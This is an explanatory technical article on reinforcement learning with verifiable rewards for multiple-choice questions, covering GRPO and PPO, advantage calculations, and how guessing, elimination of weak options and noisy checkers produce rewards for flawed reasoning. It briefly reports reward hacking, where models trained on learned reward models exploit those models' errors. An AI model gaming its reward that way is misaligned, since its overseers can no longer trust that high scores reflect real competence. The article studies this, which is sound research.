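# Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions: how it changes language models and how far the gains generalise

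## What it means to train a model on multiple-choice questions

Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions further trains a large language model that can already produce fluent text. The model writes some reasoning about an exam question and picks a lettered option, a short program compares the letter with the answer key, and training makes responses that ended on the right letter more likely. Researchers have tried this mostly on small and medium-sized open models, often in medicine. They disagree about how much of the gain carries over beyond the kind of question used in training.

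*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical training item from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical board exams. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, and it is getting worse even though she is drinking more water and taking cranberry extract. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The model must pick the best treatment from ampicillin (A), ceftriaxone (B), ciprofloxacin (C), doxycycline (D), nitrofurantoin (E) and "none of the above" (F). The answer key lists E as correct.

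The model receives this text inside a short template that tells it to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its final answer in another. A good response might rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline because doctors avoid them in pregnancy, note that nothing suggests a kidney infection, and choose nitrofurantoin (E). A program first checks the tags and gives −1 if they are missing or misplaced. Otherwise, it reads the letter and gives 1 for E and 0 for anything else. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so a muddled argument that ends on E also earns 1.

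Even extracting the chosen letter from a response takes care. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical model trained partly on MedQA, uses a text pattern to find the first stand-alone capital letter in the answer block. The pattern fails in under 2% of cases, and those responses count as wrong. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because they were badly formatted. This happened most often with small models and medically fine-tuned ones. Some of the early rise in reward during training can therefore come from better formatting, with no change in medical skill.

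### The basic terms

A *base model* has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next piece of text across a large body of web pages and books. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, while other studies start from instruction-tuned models. This choice can affect comparisons between studies, because a base model probably has more to gain from just learning the format.

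In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt, and training moves probability from some responses to others. A *response* (many papers say "rollout") is one complete output sampled from the policy, containing both the reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, and the final answer. In a multiple-choice question, the *stem* is the question text, the *options* are the answers offered, and the *distractors* are the wrong options.

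Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put the set-up in symbols. A response is a pair $y = (c, a)$, where $c$ is the chain of thought and $a$ the chosen option. If $o^*$ is the correct option, the reward is

$$r(y) = 1 \text{ if } a = o^*, \quad r(y) = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole set of questions. The chain of thought $c$ appears nowhere in the reward. It can change only because some chains lead to the right letter more often than others.

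The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a given text by raising the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word). With only an answer key, SFT on the urinary-infection item would just make "E" more likely right after the question. Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison model this way on the same 10,178 questions, and it could only answer without reasoning first, because it was trained only on answers. Teaching reasoning by SFT requires reasoning texts, which usually come from human experts or a stronger model.

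Reinforcement learning avoids that drawback, but a weak policy may produce so few rewarded responses that it has little to learn from. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting base models to medicine, calls this the cold start. The usual remedy is a round of SFT first, but the paper cites evidence that this may narrow the range of responses the model tries later.

### From learned rewards to checked answers

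The reward in this kind of training used to be a prediction of human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compared outputs of the language model GPT-3, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to produce outputs with high predicted scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is only an estimate, a model trained hard enough to maximise it can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

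In *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for training models after pre-training, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. They named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The function gave 10 points for a verified answer and nothing otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions that a program can check were followed. They acknowledged that earlier work had rewarded models for correct mathematics answers or for code that ran properly. Their contribution was to make the check a regular stage in building a general-purpose model. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on the word problems.

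Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got a much larger effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports applying reinforcement learning to a very large base model without prior SFT, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

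By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Researchers have since extended it to agents that use tools over many steps (*MInTRL*, 2026), but it has not replaced RLHF. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two as complements because a checked reward is less noisy than a learned one but usually measures only a narrow kind of quality, and many tasks have no check.

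Multiple-choice questions were used early in reinforcement learning for language models, though mathematics and code got most of the attention. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of the latter in chemistry. Each science question had four to eight options, and the model received a reward of 1 for choosing the correct one and 0 otherwise.

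### Why exam questions attract trainers

RLVR needs answers that a program can check, and these are scarce outside mathematics and code. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. In medicine, no simple rule can grade every free-text answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that such an answer can be partly right, incomplete, or right except for one error that would harm a patient.

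In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in the real exam questions they examined had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. For questions from many subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. Part of the reason is length, because a rule that looks for an exact match is unlikely to work on a long explanation. The reference answers in their school mathematics test sets average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, while in GSM8K, the set of school word problems that many RLVR studies use, the reference answer is a single word.

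An option letter removes this difficulty at a stroke. However long or subtle the correct answer is, it sits behind one character, and comparing characters costs almost nothing. The reward computation in *MedAgent-R1* runs entirely offline, with no calls to an outside model acting as judge. And the questions already exist in large numbers. ExamQA, the collection behind the multi-subject part of Su and colleagues' work, has 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects, among them law, economics, psychology and civil engineering. Experts wrote the questions and the answers for real examinations. (Su and colleagues themselves stripped out the wrong options and trained on the free-text answers.)

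Guo and colleagues see the distractors as a further advantage over open questions, which have no built-in wrong answers. Exam writers pick wrong answers that tempt people with a particular misunderstanding, so a model that chooses one reveals a specific confusion, and training discourages that confusion by withholding the reward.

### The doubt about a small answer space

The urinary-infection question illustrates the worry. A model with no medical knowledge picks the correct answer, E, one time in six. If it has learned that ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are unsuitable in pregnancy, it can rule them out and guess among the other four options. If it also treats "none of the above" as filler, it guesses among three and earns the reward a third of the time without knowing why nitrofurantoin is the right drug. An open-ended mathematics problem whose answer is 137 has no options to eliminate.

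Zhang and colleagues noted early on that RLVR had succeeded in mathematics and code on tasks with large answer spaces, and that it was unclear whether this success would carry over to multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues distinguish random guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten, from elimination, where a model finds the answer by ruling out weak distractors. For these reasons, some laboratories drop or rewrite multiple-choice questions.

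Sampling many responses to the same question makes it almost certain that at least one will be correct by chance. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If the model guessed at random among six options each time, at least one response would be correct about 95% of the time, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess.

It is less clear how much harm lucky guesses and elimination do. Luck rewards good and bad reasoning equally, so over enough samples the better reasoning should still receive more reward. Luck may even ease the cold start, since a weak model gets at least some rewards. Elimination seems the more serious problem because it is rewarded reliably, so reinforcement learning strengthens it. Some elimination does reflect real knowledge, as when a doctor rules out doxycycline for a pregnant patient. It becomes a problem when the model relies on the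 options for reasoning it would have to do unaided in a clinic, where there is no list to choose from.

### What "generalise" can mean

What happens after training determines whether the doubt matters in practice. Papers on this subject use "generalise" to mean quite different things.

*In-distribution* testing uses new questions of the same kind as the training questions. For example, a model trains on one part of MedQA and is tested on another. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise the training questions, but any trick that works on MedQA's answer options will also work on the test questions.

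A model can be tested on subjects it was not trained on, such as law or physics after training on medicine. A gain on these tests suggests that the model has learned something about reasoning, or at least about answering exam questions, that does not depend on the facts of one field.

Tests with **new answer formats** remove the options, so the model has to produce the answer in its own words. This is the most direct way to test the worry that gains may come from guessing and elimination, since both are much harder without a list of options.

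The common label *out-of-distribution* does not distinguish between these. Strictly, it means only that the test questions come from a different source than the training questions. Zhang and colleagues use it for 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, on which their model beat the SFT comparison by about 8 percentage points. *MedAgent-R1* uses it for the medical part of the older benchmark MMLU. Both tests change the source but keep the field and the lettered options, so a good score on them is evidence of only slightly broader generalisation than a good score on new MedQA questions.

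Some changes of format are larger than others. A short answer without options is still right or wrong, but a long piece of advice to a patient has no single correct version, and people judge it on qualities such as completeness and clarity. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. It found that with a rule-based check, the quality of open-ended answers stayed low whatever the prompts were, and that improving it required a learned reward model. This is a reason to distinguish answering correctly without options from writing a good free-form answer, although the study was not specifically about option letters.

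The same few tests recur throughout this research:

| Test | What it contains | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Four options, more in the original version |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, with subjects from law to physics | Up to ten options |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level medical questions | Options |
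| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Four options |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines | Up to ten options |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | A number or expression, no options |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images such as diagrams, charts and scans | Mostly options |

MedXpertQA is a much harder medical exam than MedQA. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, a mix of small open models and larger ones such as GPT-5.2, and the mean score was 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. When a study of medical training also reports MATH-500, that result should be considered separately, because MATH-500 differs from the training questions in both subject and answer format, and either difference could explain a gain or a loss.

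## How a correct letter becomes a change in the model

The reward is one number for a finished response, and the trainer has to turn it into changes to billions of weights. It samples several responses to the same question, compares their rewards, and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. Most studies of multiple-choice training do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems.

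### One training step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, used GRPO to train AlphaMed, a medical model built on instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their 300 training steps went roughly like this:

1. Take 64 exam questions and sample 8 responses to each from the current model, which makes 512 responses.
2. Find the final answer in each response. The model has to end with its letter in a box, a bit of typesetting code that a program can easily locate.
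3. Give a reward of 1 if the boxed letter matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compare the 8 rewards for each question and compute an *advantage* for each response, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

The next step samples fresh responses from the adjusted model. Over the whole run the model wrote about 154,000 responses.

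Step 1 relies on random sampling. If the model wrote the same response 8 times, the rewards would all be equal and there would be nothing to compare.

### Variants of the reward rule

Studies differ mostly in how they treat badly formatted responses. AlphaMed gives 0 for an answer outside the box, the same as for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues give −1 for bad formatting, as in the urinary-infection example. *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study of training on many subjects at once, checks accuracy and format separately and gives 1 only if both pass.

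*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration, the model's tendency to try varied responses. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model more often gave its answer at the start of the reasoning instead of working towards it. They trained with an older algorithm than GRPO. This matters because GRPO cancels out the effect of some of these reward choices.

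### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the trainer samples $G$ responses to a question and they receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Subtracting the mean turns a reward into a comparison. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, wrong responses would contribute nothing to the update. After the subtraction they have negative advantages, so training also pushes the model away from them.

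If 2 of 8 responses to the urinary-infection question choose nitrofurantoin (E), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two correct responses have the same total weight as the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign.

If 7 of the 8 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.875. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the wrong one gets about −2.65. GRPO gives the larger advantage, positive or negative, to the rarer outcome in the group.

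Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write this in a general form. If $\hat{\rho}$ is the fraction of correct responses in the group, a correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-\hat{\rho})/\hat{\rho}}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\hat{\rho}/(1-\hat{\rho})}$. For a group of 8 this gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Size factor of the group's update |
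|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The last column comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Let $s_i$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make response $i$ more likely. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of these directions over the $k$ correct responses, and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Adding up all the responses, each multiplied by its advantage, gives

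$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i s_i = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards what the correct responses have in common and away from what the wrong ones share. The fraction in front scales the update. It equals the standard deviation of the rewards and is largest when the group splits evenly. If the contrast between right and wrong responses is equally large, a group with only one correct response therefore produces a smaller update than an evenly split group, even though that one response gets a very large advantage.

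When all 8 responses are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question doesn't change the weights. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which training software treats as zero.) *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with both right and wrong responses.

If a reward takes only two values, GRPO's rescaling means that the choice of those values doesn't affect the advantages, so *DAPO*'s 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as AlphaMed's 1 and 0.

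A third reward value does change the advantages. Suppose GRPO used Zhang and colleagues' rule on a group with 2 correct letters, 5 wrong letters and 1 badly formatted response. The advantages would be about +1.46, −0.21 and −1.88, so the badly formatted response would be penalised much more than any single wrong letter. If one response broke the format and the other seven were well formatted but wrong, those seven would each get +0.38. The model would then learn the format, but its wrong answers would also become slightly more likely.

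Some versions of GRPO, of which Dr. GRPO is the best known, skip the division by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the group with 2 correct responses would have advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, GRPO without the division directly maximises average accuracy, apart from a constant factor, while GRPO with the division maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The division therefore puts extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. Bay and Yearick calculate that a small gain in accuracy counts more than twice as much on a question the model gets right 5% or 95% of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

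### The full GRPO objective

The advantages enter a larger formula, which the trainer tries to maximise. In the notation used here, the objective in *DeepSeekMath* is the expected average of one score per response,

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right],$$

where the score of response $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

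with

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid q, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid q, y_{i,<t})}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The model's weights, which training adjusts |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over questions and over the responses sampled for them |
| $q$ | The question, including its options |
| $G$ | The number of responses sampled for each question |
| $y_i$, $\lvert y_i\rvert$ | The $i$-th response, and its length in tokens |
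| $y_{i,t}$, $y_{i,<t}$ | Token number $t$ of that response, and all the tokens before it |
| $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The model being adjusted, and the copy of it that wrote the responses |
| $w_{i,t}$ | How much more or less likely the token has become since sampling |
| $\hat{A}_i$ | The advantage of response $i$ |
| $\varepsilon$ | The clipping range, often 0.2 |
| $D_{i,t}$, $\beta$ | The KL penalty for that token, and its weight |

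Right after sampling, the two models are identical and every $w_{i,t}$ equals 1. If the trainer makes only one update per batch of responses, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, clipping has no effect and the formula reduces to raising or lowering each token's probability in proportion to its response's advantage. Dividing by $|y_i|$ makes training treat long and short responses differently, which affects how response length develops.

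*Clipping* matters when the trainer makes several updates with the same responses. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once a token's probability has risen by 20%. This restricts rare tokens much more than likely ones. As *DAPO* points out, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28% to leave more room for unusual responses.

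The *KL penalty* discourages the model from drifting far from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. For each token it is

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to that token. The penalty is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* sets its weight $\beta$ to 0.04 and Akter and colleagues to 0.001, while AlphaMed's objective has no such term. *DAPO* drops it too, on the argument that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from where it started anyway. The case for keeping it seems stronger with a learned reward model, because there the penalty also protects against exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

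### How PPO differs

Zhang and colleagues used *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became the usual algorithm for RLHF. For a single response $y$ to a question, its objective for language models is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\right].$$

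"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" introduced clipping and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.74 with the best KL penalty in place of clipping, and −0.39 with neither.

The main difference from GRPO lies in the advantage, which has an index $t$ because each token gets its own. PPO trains a second network, the *value function* $V$, to predict from the question and the text so far how much reward the response will end up with. The advantage then depends on how the prediction changes:

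$$A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the question plus the tokens written before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. The reward for the answer comes only at the end of the response. Zhang and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from the reward at every token, whereas GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, each between 0 and 1, determine the weight given to later changes.

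Suppose the value function predicts a 30% chance of success on the urinary-infection question, and the prediction rises to 40% after the model writes that doxycycline is unsuitable in pregnancy. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the advantages of the tokens in that sentence add up to 0.1, whether or not the final answer is correct. A later mistake in the same response could receive a negative advantage.

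This is more precise than GRPO's single score if the value function is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value function. It is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict well at every token when normally only the last token receives a reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which requires sampling more responses per question.

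### One score for the whole response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, from the first word of the reasoning to the final letter.

One of the two correct responses to the urinary-infection question might say that ciprofloxacin is safe in pregnancy, then prefer nitrofurantoin because of antibiotic resistance, and answer E. The false statement about ciprofloxacin would get +1.73, the same as the letter. Another response might correctly rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline but go wrong at the end and answer A. Its sound steps would get −0.58. Training strengthens or weakens each step according to whether the final answer is correct, even though the step may have had little to do with that answer.

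Training on many groups can correct some of this. A step that appears equally often in right and wrong responses receives positive and negative advantages that tend to cancel, so training mainly reinforces steps that occur more often with the right letter. A false statement that does not make the right letter less likely tends to persist, because the reward does not discourage it overall.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained method, in which another model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that end at or after that token. This method reintroduces a learned reward, which the model being trained may learn to exploit.

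### What the options change

So far nothing depends on the question having options. Their effect shows up in how often a group contains both right and wrong responses, since only those groups produce an update. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ each time, all $G$ responses are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

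$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A model that guesses uniformly among $n$ options has $p = 1/n$. With four options, the probability that all 8 responses are wrong is $0.75^8 \approx 0.10$, and the probability that all are right is negligible, so about 90% of groups are mixed. For comparison, the last row below shows an open-ended question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts.

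| Question | Chance of a correct response | Mixed groups with 8 responses | Mixed groups with 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options, guessing | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 4 options, guessing | 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 6 options, guessing | 17% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 options, guessing | 10% | 57% | 81% |
| Open-ended, nearly unsolvable | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On the open-ended question, more than 99% of groups of 8 samples do not change the model. Drawing more samples will not help if the model can never find the answer.

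This is a common obstacle in training on mathematics. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected open-ended problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and found that running GRPO on them directly brought little or no improvement. Bay and Yearick examined less extreme material, using the recorded success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no update with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. These figures include problems the model always gets right.

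Researchers can overcome the obstacle by giving partial credit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a judge model to score how far a wrong solution got, so that eight wrong answers can still receive different rewards. Multiple-choice questions avoid the obstacle without a judge, because a guess is sometimes right.

The table assumes a model with no preference among the options, which is rare in practice. If a model strongly favours ciprofloxacin and picks the correct answer, nitrofurantoin, only 1% of the time, a group of 8 answers is mixed only about 8% of the time, even with six options. A tempting distractor can therefore make a multiple-choice question provide almost as little training signal as an open-ended one.

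A mixed group produced by guessing does change the weights, but probably not very usefully. If the letter has nothing to do with the reasoning before it, the reasoning in correct responses is no different on average from the reasoning in wrong ones, so the updates to the reasoning tokens cancel out over many groups, leaving only noise. But the final letter in every rewarded response to the urinary-infection question is E, so the probability of E goes up each time. The model would gradually memorise the answer to this question, much as it would under SFT on answers alone.

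A model often has partial knowledge without knowing the answer, and a correct response earns the same reward whether it came from knowledge or luck. If 2 of 8 responses to an open-ended question are correct, the model can probably find the answer about a quarter of the time. On a question with four options, random guessing also gets 2 of 8 correct on average. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 in both cases.

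Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, quantify this ambiguity. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it is above the guessing rate, which is $1/n$ for $n$ options. They estimate the probability that a question is solvable from the model's sampled responses, assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely. With four options, this probability is about 60% when 2 of 8 responses are correct and about 95% when 4 are.

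They also sampled 32 responses per question on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions with five options, and had a language model judge the reasoning. When only a few of the 32 responses reached the right letter, often none had sound reasoning. A correct response in such a group is likely to earn a *spurious reward*, meaning a reward for a right letter after flawed reasoning, and GRPO gives these rare correct responses the largest positive advantage. Options thus produce updates on questions the model can't solve, but whether it learns anything from them depends on how often sound reasoning led to the rewarded letter.

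## When wrong reasoning is rewarded, and how the wrong options control it

The harm from spurious rewards depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches the right letter. Question writers can partly control this through the number of wrong options and how tempting they are. Guo and colleagues put this into a short formula and tested both factors in training runs.

### Where spurious rewards come from

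Suppose a share $x$ of responses reason soundly and reach the right letter with probability $\alpha$, while the rest reason badly and reach it with probability $\beta$. The chance of a reward is then

$$\Pr[r=1] = x\alpha + (1-x)\beta.$$

The second term is the rate of spurious rewards. Guo and colleagues model $\beta$ as a mixture of two kinds of flawed reasoning:

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

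Here $n$ is the number of options, and $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, which succeeds one time in $n$. The remaining weight, $1-\lambda$, goes to systematic preferences, such as ruling out options that look silly. $s$ is how often such a preference picks the right option. Weak distractors raise $s$ because the model can discard them without understanding the question, while strong distractors, which match a misconception the model has, lower it.

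Suppose a model gives 100 responses to a question with four options. In 40 of them, it reasons soundly and chooses the right letter. In the other 60, it guesses at random, and 15 of the guesses are correct. Of the 55 rewarded responses, 15, or about 27%, have flawed reasoning. With ten options, only 6 of the 60 guesses are correct, so the flawed share of rewarded responses drops to 6 in 46, or about 13%.

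Flawed reasoning earns a considerably larger share of the rewards when it can eliminate wrong options. If half of the 60 flawed responses use a preference that leads them to the right option 80% of the time, they earn 24 rewards, and the 30 guessers earn another 7.5. About 44% of the rewards then go to flawed reasoning. Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowers this share only to 40% if the new distractors are as easy to eliminate as the old ones.

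No one can determine $\lambda$ and $s$ from a single set of responses, since a flawed response that ends on the right letter looks much the same either way. The formula is mainly useful for separating two things that a question writer can change.

### Why random guessing mostly costs time

Training makes guessing less likely overall, even though 27% of the rewards in the four-option example go to lucky guesses, because it also penalises the guesses that fail. When 55% of responses in a large group are correct, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of about +0.90 and each wrong one about −1.11. Only a quarter of guesses are correct, so the average advantage of a guess is about −0.60.

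Whether GRPO makes sound reasoning more or less likely depends on the gap $\alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities that sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely whenever $\alpha > \beta$. If sound reasoning always succeeds and flawed reasoning guesses uniformly among $n$ options, the gap is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. Guessing therefore shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it.

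Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what a smaller gap does to the speed of learning. They study checkers that sometimes accept bad responses or reject good ones, and define $J$ as the acceptance rate for good responses minus the acceptance rate for bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned, $J$ is exactly $\alpha - \beta$. In a simplified model of GRPO with one good and one bad kind of response, the probability $u$ of a bad response changes as

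$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a positive $J$ the bad responses die out, at zero the model drifts, and with a negative $J$ they take over. When the checker never rejects a good response, $u$ eventually falls as $4/(\eta^2 J t^2)$, so reaching a given level takes $1/\sqrt{J}$ times as many steps as with perfect rewards. By that formula, guessing would lengthen late training by about 15% with four options and 41% with two, which is a tolerable price.

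Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mainly slow learning. In one study they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, and slower learning can become a permanent loss when the training budget is fixed.

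In a small test on multiple-choice questions, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on another 198. Its score rose from 54.0% before training to a best of 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.3% with 30% noise. They ran each setting only once. The noise also reversed the rewards of a whole group of responses at a time, which disrupts training less than guessing does, because lucky guesses affect responses individually. In their coding experiments with the same model, flipping 10% of the rewards response by response lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping the rewards of 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891.

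### When a shortcut can win

All this assumes that flawed reasoning succeeds less often than sound reasoning, which may not hold when the distractors are weak. If eliminating implausible options and reasoning carefully each find the answer 90% of the time, the gap between their success rates is zero. If careful reasoning takes more steps and fails more often, the gap is negative and training favours elimination.

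Even with no gap, one route can crowd out the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study checkers that accept every correct response and also some incorrect ones. Their analysis carries over if one sorts responses into right letters with sound reasoning ($S$), right letters with flawed reasoning ($F$) and wrong letters ($W$). Let $v_S$, $v_F$ and $v_W$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each group more likely, and let $f$ be the flawed share of the rewarded responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, $f$ grows when

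$$(v_F - v_S)\cdot(v_S - v_W) + f\,\lVert v_F - v_S\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the weight change that favours sound responses over wrong ones also favours flawed responses over sound ones. The second term is never negative, and it arises because flawed responses affect the weight update in proportion to their share of the rewards.

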